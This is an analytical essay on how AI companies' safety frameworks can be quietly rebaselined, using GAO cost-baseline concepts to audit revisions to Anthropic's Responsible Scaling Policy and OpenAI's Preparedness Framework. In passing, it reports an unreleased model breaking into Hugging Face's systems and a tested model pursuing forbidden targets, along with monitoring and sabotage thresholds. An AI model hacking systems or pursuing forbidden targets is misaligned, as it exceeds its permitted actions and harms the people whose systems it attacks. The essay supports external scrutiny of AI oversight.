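# Designing AI safety commitments that resist quiet rebaselining of thresholds

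## What it means to move a safety threshold

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which abilities would make its models dangerous and which safeguards it will have in place when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

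Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and Anthropic's reached its ninth version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A rewrite may fix a mistake or remove an obligation that the company was about to miss, and someone who reads only the new text cannot tell which. The difference now matters in law too. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, and California requires the largest developers to comply with the framework they publish.

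### One commitment, taken apart

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays release or development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons.

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a decision. A model crosses one such threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

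Nobody can observe that chance directly, because that would require novices to try to build and release real weapons, some with the model and some without it. Companies therefore need an operational test, the measurement or judgement they use to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators can give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. More often they ask the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A low score is reassuring, because a model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to manage the real task. A high score is less informative, because the model may be dangerous or the questions may be too easy. One reason frameworks come under pressure as models improve is that models start to score too high for the existing tests to rule out danger. The company must then find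 a harder test or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

The safeguards in the Carnegie example cover release and storage. The company may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the company cannot meet these conditions, it does not release the model or even store it, and it probably has to pause development earlier, when warning signs appear.

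### Baselines and how they move

The terms for describing changes to such a promise come from American public spending. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an independent, non-partisan agency that works for Congress. A 1921 act created it to investigate how the government uses public money, and its auditors have spent decades comparing the results of federal projects with the promises made for them.

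A baseline is the recorded target against which people measure later performance. In GAO's *Information Technology* (2008), the baseline for a federal computer project consists of its cost, schedule and performance goals. Rebaselining replaces that target with a new one. GAO accepts that agencies can have valid reasons to do this, such as when a project's scope or funding changes and its managers need a realistic benchmark. But GAO warns that agencies can also rebaseline "to mask cost overruns and schedule delays".

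Rebaselining can mask cost growth even when every reported figure is accurate. The US Coast Guard rebaselined Rescue 21, its search-and-rescue radio system, four times as the projected cost rose from $250 million to $711 million. The final projection was nearly three times the original baseline, but the system could still come in exactly on budget when measured against the latest one. GAO had found the same effect in weapons programmes, where a new baseline reset measured cost growth to zero.

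Congress watches the largest of those programmes most closely. Federal law, as Congress amended it in December 2025, defines a major defence acquisition programme as one that the Secretary of Defense designates as such, or expects to cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy in 2024 dollars (Counsel Stack, *Major defense acquisition programs*). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covered 75 such programmes.

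GAO says Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 to make cost growth in major defence programmes more visible and to encourage the Department of Defense to control it. The department must notify Congress when a programme's unit cost rises past set percentages above its baseline. Each of these percentages is a breach trigger, a level set in advance at which a report or decision becomes compulsory. After the largest overruns, the department must either end the programme or certify in writing that continuing is essential to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). A certification is a signed statement by a named official that the conditions for continuing after a breach are met.

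A capability threshold serves as a baseline in a safety framework. Quiet rebaselining means revising a missed or nearly missed target so that it looks met, without saying so prominently. This is harder to catch in a safety framework than in a weapons budget, where the baseline is a number that can be compared with the spending in the contractor's accounts. Managers who reset a cost baseline should never alter that record of actual cost, according to GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process*, part of the agency's cost-estimating guide. A safety commitment instead consists of words, tests and dates, any of which can be revised.

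### Six places where a commitment can slip

Suppose a company commits not to release any model that can help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen until outside testers have tried and failed to get round its safeguards. Under the commitment, a model crosses the threshold when untrained volunteers using it complete half of a set of harmless laboratory tasks. The company also commits to testing every model every three months, including those it uses only in-house, and to publishing the scores. Each row below changes only one part of the commitment.

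| Where it slips | Invented revision |
|---|---|
| The threshold's wording | "Help an untrained person" becomes "help an untrained person far more than a search engine would". |
| The operational test | Volunteers must complete four-fifths of the tasks, up from half. |
| The safeguard required | The company's own staff take over from the outside testers. |
| The models and uses covered | The commitment applies only to models on public sale, so an in-house research model escapes it. |
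| The date of assessment | Tests move from every three months to every six, and the next one falls after the spring launch. |
| The way the result is reported | The company stops publishing scores and publishes the words "below the threshold". |

A threshold's wording is the easiest part to watch, but its meaning can change without an edit. Among the policies METR collected, Amazon's weapons threshold depends on whether a model gives material help beyond publicly available research and tools, so a model has to give more help to reach it as public tools improve. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so later improvements don't move it.

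A test can also loosen while its pass mark stays the same. A model that seems incapable may succeed with different prompts, further training or more tools, as the Carnegie paper explains, so evaluators who try less hard will record a lower score. For example, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy revisions that some evaluations under its first policy lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

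Changes to the safeguard or to the coverage tend to appear further down a document, in definitions and footnotes. Anthropic used a footnote in 2025 to narrow the range of insiders its security standard had to protect against. Coverage can also change through the grading of capabilities. OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. If a company with such a scheme moved a capability from Critical to High, it would loosen its rules for in-house work without changing the clauses that cover it.

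Changes to testing dates are often only administrative. Anthropic doubled its three-month testing interval after one round ran three days late, and it published the delay and the change together. A longer interval matters most when a company trains and releases a model between tests.

Reporting is the last step in the process, and it can hide changes made at any earlier step. Contractors who rebaseline a programme often erase its past variances, the gaps between plan and performance. GAO warns that this "masks true performance" and that new trends may take several months to appear. Similar information is lost when a company stops publishing a model's scores and reports only whether it crossed the threshold. Outsiders can no longer see whether the model fell far short or stopped just below, so they get no warning when the next model will probably cross.

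### Telling correction from concealment

Three questions help distinguish the two kinds of revision. Would the old version have required something that the new one does not? Did the company disclose that difference? Was a decision pending when the company made the revision?

Applying the old version to the facts on the day of the revision shows what it would have required. Suppose the invented company raises its pass mark from half of the laboratory tasks to four-fifths. If its best model gets volunteers through a fifth of the tasks, the change lifts no obligation that day. If a new model gets them through three-fifths, the old version would have kept it off the market until outside testers had finished, while the new version lets the company release it without waiting. Judging the edit therefore requires the model's score as well as the two texts.

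Disclosing that a threshold has moved means naming the obligation that lapsed, as in "Under the previous version this model would have needed outside testing, and it no longer does." A statement like "We have clarified our evaluation criteria" omits that information. A redline, a copy of the document that marks every change from the previous version, helps readers find the edit but leaves them to work out its consequences. A change record, a permanent public list of every revision with its date, reason and approver, also states how each revision affects past and pending decisions.

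A pending decision might be a release awaiting approval, a test due soon or a safeguard behind schedule. Revising a threshold while a decision is pending is only weak evidence of bad faith, because people examine a test most closely when a model first comes close to failing it, and are most likely to find a real flaw then. But the revision also determines the pending decision, and the company approving it has a launch at stake. The company ought to explain the change more fully than it would if no decision were pending.

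A revision is quiet rebaselining if the old version would have required more than the new one, the company did not say so, and a decision was pending. If the company did name the dropped obligation, the change may still be unwise, but outsiders can dispute its reasons. Silence when no decision is pending is less serious, though it may cause harm later, when a model reaches the softened threshold and few people remember the old one. If the old version would have required nothing more, now or in the foreseeable future, the revision is a clarification or a tightening.

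This test ignores motive because outsiders can rarely establish it, and the same edit can both fix a real flaw and allow a launch that would otherwise have been blocked. A revision made for good reasons can also still lose information. GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules*, another chapter of the cost guide, describes the Airborne Laser, whose main development contract grew from about $1 billion in 1996 to about $2 billion in 2003 through several restructurings and new baselines. The main cause was unforeseen difficulty in making and integrating the technology, which is a good reason to revise a plan, but the Missile Defense Agency still could not assure decision-makers that its projections of the remaining cost were reliable.

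Outsiders may lack the information to apply the test. They need the old text, the scores and some idea of what the company was about to release, and the company controls all three unless it has bound itself to publish them.

### Why a ban on revision is no answer

A company that promised never to change its thresholds would avoid these problems, but it would be stuck with its early mistakes. Early thresholds are often wrong because they describe abilities that no model yet has and rely on tests from a very young field. The Carnegie paper warned in 2024 that many of the evaluations and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic also had to clarify the wording of one threshold in April 2026, five weeks after publishing it, because readers could interpret it in two ways.

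Keeping a bad target also does harm. GAO's cost guide warns that measuring work against an unrealistic baseline can make a poor position worse, because very large variances hide newer problems that managers could still fix. A capability test that flags every new model, harmless or not, would fail in a similar way, because staff would learn to explain the flags away. A fixed target does not guarantee honest reporting either. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found weapons programmes that kept their delivery dates while interim milestones slipped, and it treated the unchanged dates as a reason to doubt the estimates.

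A milder rule would let companies tighten thresholds but never loosen them, so they could still respond to dangers nobody foresaw. But if a company set a threshold too low by mistake, its safety staff would have to keep spending time on harmless models indefinitely. Companies that knew they could never loosen a promise would also have a strong reason to make the first version vague or undemanding.

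GAO says programmes may rebaseline but should seldom need to. It notes that a programme that keeps changing its baseline can appear to be hiding its real performance, and that decision-makers then lose confidence in it. When a change is necessary, GAO advises managers to keep reporting against the old baseline until the new one is in place. A company that discovered a faulty test halfway through assessing a model could likewise publish the old test's result alongside the result from its replacement.

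## How AI companies have revised their thresholds since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, and both have rewritten them since. Outsiders can audit these revisions from public documents by collecting every version, identifying and classifying each change, and comparing its date with the company's model releases.

### How to audit a revision history

A policy's versions are easiest to collect when the company lists them. The contents page of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists all nine versions with their dates. Five date from September 2023 to February 2026, and the other four from April to July 2026. The collection should include companion documents, because an obligation can move from one document to another. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices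 fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic has a similar Frontier Compliance Framework.

Companies do not always supply a redline showing what changed between versions. In May 2025, Anthropic's updates page linked a redline only for the latest revision, so anyone comparing older versions had to make their own. A company's summary of changes is quicker to read, but the company chooses what goes into it.

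Each change then gets two labels, one for the part of the commitment it alters (threshold, operational test, safeguard, coverage, date or reporting) and one for its direction. A change is tighter if it raises the requirements for some model or use, and looser if it lowers them. Deleting a category of risk counts as a change to the thresholds.

Some edits tighten a threshold in one respect and loosen it in another. In version 3.0, from February 2026, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapon had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. By version 3.4, in July, a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 was enough, which tightened the threshold. But the model now had to be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading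 specialists. A model could give significant help without doing that, so this part looks looser. Anthropic also fixed the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021. An auditor who logged all this as a single tightening or loosening would mislead readers.

Last, the auditor sets the date of each revision against the company's model releases, to see whether a decision was pending.

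### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards models several generations away would need. But it promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

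In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic moved away from tests fixed in advance and towards an affirmative case, a written argument based on the evidence available at the time. This suits a new science in which tests soon become outdated, but it also gives outsiders less to hold the company to, because a written argument has no preset pass mark.

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 and committed instead to reviewing its thresholds whenever it reached a new level. It also added thresholds for more dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to state weapons programmes. On 22 May, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. It called this a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them.

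Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* appeared the same day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is approaching a threshold, and that these were still missing.

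Obsolete also corrected its account of how quietly Anthropic had dropped the promise. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not mention the change, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. A reader commented on the article that the change was also in the changelog at the end of version 2.1.

The correction weakens the charge of concealment, because a diligent reader could find the lapsed promise. It does not remove the charge, because someone who read only the web page would miss that promise. Under the old version, Anthropic would also have had to publish the missing warning-sign tests when it released Opus 4, or say openly that it could not yet write them.

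### Version 2.2 and the insider threat

Anthropic published the next revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Version 2.2 removed "sophisticated insiders" from that list, meaning employees with access to systems that process the weights.

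Anthropic called the change minor. The main reason for ASL-3 was the danger that amateurs would use a model to make weapons, and Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to that danger. It also argued that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job do not depend on theft.

Critics replied that outsiders could not tell how minor the change was. Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access or which systems counted, and a broad reading could include much of its technical staff. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an insider's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against outsiders either. Thieves might also want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread. The ASL-3 standard also has to hold until ASL-4 replaces it, and by then the models it protects could be far more dangerous than Opus 4.

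Anthropic may also have breached the policy before revising it. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, so Anthropic was in breach if it reached that point before 14 May with measures that met only the softer standard. There are also innocent explanations for the timing. For example, Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security review may have exposed a problem that the company contained until the revision. To settle the matter, outsiders would need the date Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and an assessment of the company's security against the old text.

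Anthropic did disclose this edit, with an explanation and a redline. But neither text shows whether the old standard would have delayed the launch.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

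Its main argument concerns competition. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which proved neither safety nor danger. An extensive laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.
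- Governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described its strictest security standard for model weights, known as SL5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

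Critics focused on the effects the pause commitment had even without being used. According to GovAI, it increased the reputational damage from releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not have the same effect. GovAI also feared that other companies would cite the change to justify weakening their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

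Some people also lost trust in Anthropic's other promises. Since its first version, the policy had included an exception that let the company relax its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, and Anthropic widened that exception in version 2.0. GovAI therefore thinks the promise was always conditional and a pause was always unlikely. That makes the loss in February 2026 smaller, but it also means many people had relied on a promise that was weaker than it looked. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

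The argument about incentives is the hardest for defenders of the old policy to answer, because it applies to any threshold with expensive consequences. One remedy is to remove the consequences, and another is to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also gives evidence for keeping firm obligations when it says that having to comply with ASL-3 led it to build increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content. In version 3.0, it hopes to create similar pressure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

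Other parts of the revision also loosened the policy. Security against theft by states (RAND's SL4) became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic specified safeguards only one capability level ahead, down from two. It also dropped the threshold for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, along with the affirmative case it had promised to write once a model reached it. Anthropic replaced that threshold with a single one for much faster AI progress, which it has since reworded.

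Anthropic also tightened some commitments in the same document. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did, and to make a significant effort to match a rival's more effective safeguards where the cost was comparable. It added a threshold for models in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, such as training their own successors. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any in-house models that pose significant extra risks. Old roadmaps stay online, and the company said it would try not to weaken a goal simply because it could not meet it. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. GovAI's view of the revision went from rather negative to more positive on closer reading, and it preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise the company would not keep.

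Anthropic was open about at least the main change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, announcing that its approach had changed and explaining why at length. The timing is less clear, because the old version might soon have required further action. The company said it was acting before it reached the higher levels, but also that its models had clearly approached some thresholds and that it could not tell whether they had passed them.

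Anthropic did not explain one change, which was removing radiological and nuclear risks from the policy. GovAI guessed that Anthropic no longer considered them likely to cause a catastrophe. A change like this is easy to miss when so much attention is on the pause.

### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 keeps only the top two grades. The company said the lower ones had played no operational part in its work. This is reasonable for release decisions, but the lower grades could also give outsiders early warning. OpenAI still promises to publish evaluation results for major releases, which preserves some of that warning.

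In the same revision, OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion, which the first version had included, did not meet the criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also said that many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole.

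The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects sharply to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion under the framework. The first version had described a critical level of persuasive ability that society could not be expected to handle, and a preparedness framework is supposed to track dangers well before they arrive. OpenAI can answer that a framework covering every serious social harm would lose its focus. But the company wrote the criteria and applied them to persuasion in the same revision, so outsiders could not debate them before they took effect. OpenAI has since listed a related risk, harmful manipulation, among the risk tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal companion from May 2026.

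OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of research categories, which it studies but does not tie to fixed capability thresholds. It said it did this because nobody can fully assess nuclear weapons work outside a classified setting. OpenAI also split up the old category of model autonomy. Self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, remained a tracked risk with its own thresholds, while long-range autonomy and the ability to replicate and survive independently moved to the research list.

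OpenAI tightened other parts of its Preparedness Framework. It introduced Safeguards Reports, in which staff must set out how a severe harm could happen and how well each protection works. It described testing in more detail, including the use of model variants that rarely refuse dangerous requests and the best available supporting tools. It also required safeguards against models with High cyber capability acting harmfully when OpenAI uses them on a large scale in-house. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this attention to in-house use much better than the first version's single sentence on alignment. But it criticizes the framework for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

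AI companies borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI says in footnotes that its new reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped inform its five criteria. If good ideas spread this way, it is reasonable for GovAI to worry that weaker commitments will too.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), disclosed that the company had removed persuasion and reduced the number of levels to two. It also mentioned a new provision for adjusting safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI released its o3 model the next day. It said then that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the old version may have required nothing extra. To tell whether the old version would have required more for persuasion, an outsider would need to know how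 o3 would have scored under the old grades.

### A critical model before a third version

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at that level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

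On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company would change its safety framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the existing framework.

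The expected update does not appear to have come first. A third version also does not seem to have appeared by 18 November, the date of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on how one reads it. The company paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. OpenAI could say that the duty to halt began only when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and that the necessary safeguards existed by then. A stricter reader could say that the duty began on 7 August, when the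 company could no longer rule out the danger, or that OpenAI should have added the new standards to the framework before resuming development.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice became stricter in ways that a comparison of framework versions does not show. The company introduced stronger isolation for code written by models, and monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

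### Counting the changes

The table lists the main changes that the companies or their critics have singled out, up to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A full line-by-line comparison of the policies would show smaller changes too.

| Version | Change | Part affected | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Case argued from current evidence in place of preset tests | Operational test | Unclear |
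| | Wider exception for rivals' conduct | Safeguard | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025, seven weeks before Opus 4 | End of the promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Operational test | Looser |
| | New thresholds for more dangerous abilities | Threshold | Tighter |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 | Narrower range of insiders in the security standard | Safeguard | Looser |
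| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | End of the implied promise to pause | Safeguard | Looser |
| | Security against states now only a recommendation | Safeguard | Looser |
| | End of the entry-level researcher threshold | Threshold | Looser |
| | Removal of nuclear and radiological risks | Threshold | Looser |
| | New sabotage threshold | Threshold | Tighter |
| | ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do | Safeguard | Tighter |
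| | Effort to match rivals' better safeguards | Safeguard | Tighter |
| | Regular Risk Reports, including some in-house models | Reporting | Tighter |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025, one day before o3 | End of the low and medium grades | Reporting | Unclear |
| | Removal of persuasion | Threshold | Looser |
| | Nuclear and radiological risks now a research topic | Threshold | Looser |
| | Autonomy and self-replication now research topics | Threshold | Looser |
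| | Exception for rivals' conduct | Safeguard | Looser |
| | Safeguards Reports | Safeguard | Tighter |
| | Fuller testing methods | Operational test | Tighter |
| | Protection against harmful models used in-house | Safeguard | Tighter |

Eleven of the 21 changes are looser, eight are tighter and two are unclear. These totals depend on how finely one divides each revision, and they give the end of a pause commitment the same weight as a new testing method, so the content of the changes is more informative. In version 3.0, Anthropic mostly replaced commitments to restrain its own actions with commitments to explain them. Even its new sabotage threshold commits the company only to describing its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on how much pressure publication puts on Anthropic, which still sets its own goals, judges its own progress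 and decides what to redact.

These are also only two of the twelve companies with frameworks. The count does not show which direction Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have moved, and each would need its own audit.

### What published versions leave out

Comparing versions of a framework catches edits, but a company can change how it applies a commitment without rewording it, as the dispute over OpenAI's duty to halt shows. It can also fail to meet a commitment. An auditor therefore also has to read release announcements and evaluation reports, and check whether the company met the requirements in force at each release.

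Published versions also contain little about the people who apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a month before the company announced that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI said the team remained. A company can keep its thresholds the same while reassigning the staff who judge whether a model has crossed them, and a redline of the framework would not show the change.

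## Anthropic's automated research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's current policy has one threshold for AI that speeds up research. The company rewrote the definition in April and July 2026, reported in August that research was not yet moving twice as fast, and declared in November that it had met the threshold. METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at the company between the August report and the November declaration, thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

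The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company assesses only AI research, the field that probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than others. Faster AI research could also hasten the other dangers the policy covers, because better models would help build still better ones, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

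### Three definitions in under five months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave a one-sentence working definition of the threshold, based on what a single model would have to be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it with two alternatives, either of which is enough to meet the threshold. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other parts of the policy, and Version 3.4 narrowed the second alternative.

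| | Version 3.0, 24 February | Version 3.1, 2 April | Version 3.4, 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the threshold | A model that could compress two years of progress into one | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | As in 3.1 |
| Reference rate for the doubling | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate Anthropic has seen without such help |
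| Evidence | A judgement about the model | A doubling that Anthropic observes or expects | As in 3.1 |
| Cause | The model | Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | As in 3.1 |
| Outlook | No condition | Continuing the trend could bring even greater acceleration | Continuing the trend seems likely to bring it |

Any acceleration that meets the July definition also meets the April one, but some that meet the April definition do not meet the July one. Fewer situations now count as crossing the threshold, so an auditor would log the July change as looser. The April change cannot be classed as simply looser or stricter, because it added a second way to cross the threshold, changed the reference rate and allowed forecasts as evidence.

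The phrase "observe or expect" introduced forecasts into the threshold, so Anthropic can declare it met before any measurement shows a doubling. This makes sense for a danger that could grow faster than anyone can measure it. But Anthropic did not specify how far ahead a forecast may look or how confident the company must be in it. If Anthropic expected its progress to double in speed next year, it could declare the threshold met now or wait, and outsiders would struggle to show that either choice broke the policy.

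### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic defines double the rate as a year in which AI makes as much progress as it would in two years at the reference rate. In the company's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Because gains compound, doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

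As Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives the example of an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up but still has to wait for a training run. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

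The choice of reference rate can decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. Suppose its models gained 10 points a year on an index before AI gave its researchers much help. The easy discoveries then run out, and without AI the pace would fall to 5 points a year, but AI tools keep it at 10. Under the April wording, the company has crossed the threshold, because 10 is double the 5 it would expect without AI. Under the July wording it has not, because it would also have to reach 20, double the fastest pace it had sustained before. Anthropic counts a pace as sustained if it lasted at least three generations of models.

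### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave a case like this as its reason for the July rewrite. According to the changelog, staff had discussed whether the threshold would count as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue unchanged, and the company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It added that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

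Anthropic explained the April rewrite more briefly. It called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory in nature", but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive and brought it closer to what the company had meant. The February sentence needed clarifying because readers could take it to refer to either a model's own contribution or the overall pace of progress.

The February reference period was also a poor choice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. If the reference rate is based on the years before that, ordinary progress was already close to double that rate before version 3.0 took effect. Epoch AI's comparison covers only about two years before the speed-up, so it does not establish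 the average for 2018 to 2024, but it suggests that the pace of progress alone could have met the first definition, even if AI had contributed little to it.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which would show changes earlier.

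The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed on 14 August and has a section on the updated threshold, so Anthropic did disclose the July rewrite to its readers. Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, because models now scored too high on its best task-based tests for the results to be reassuring.

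The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

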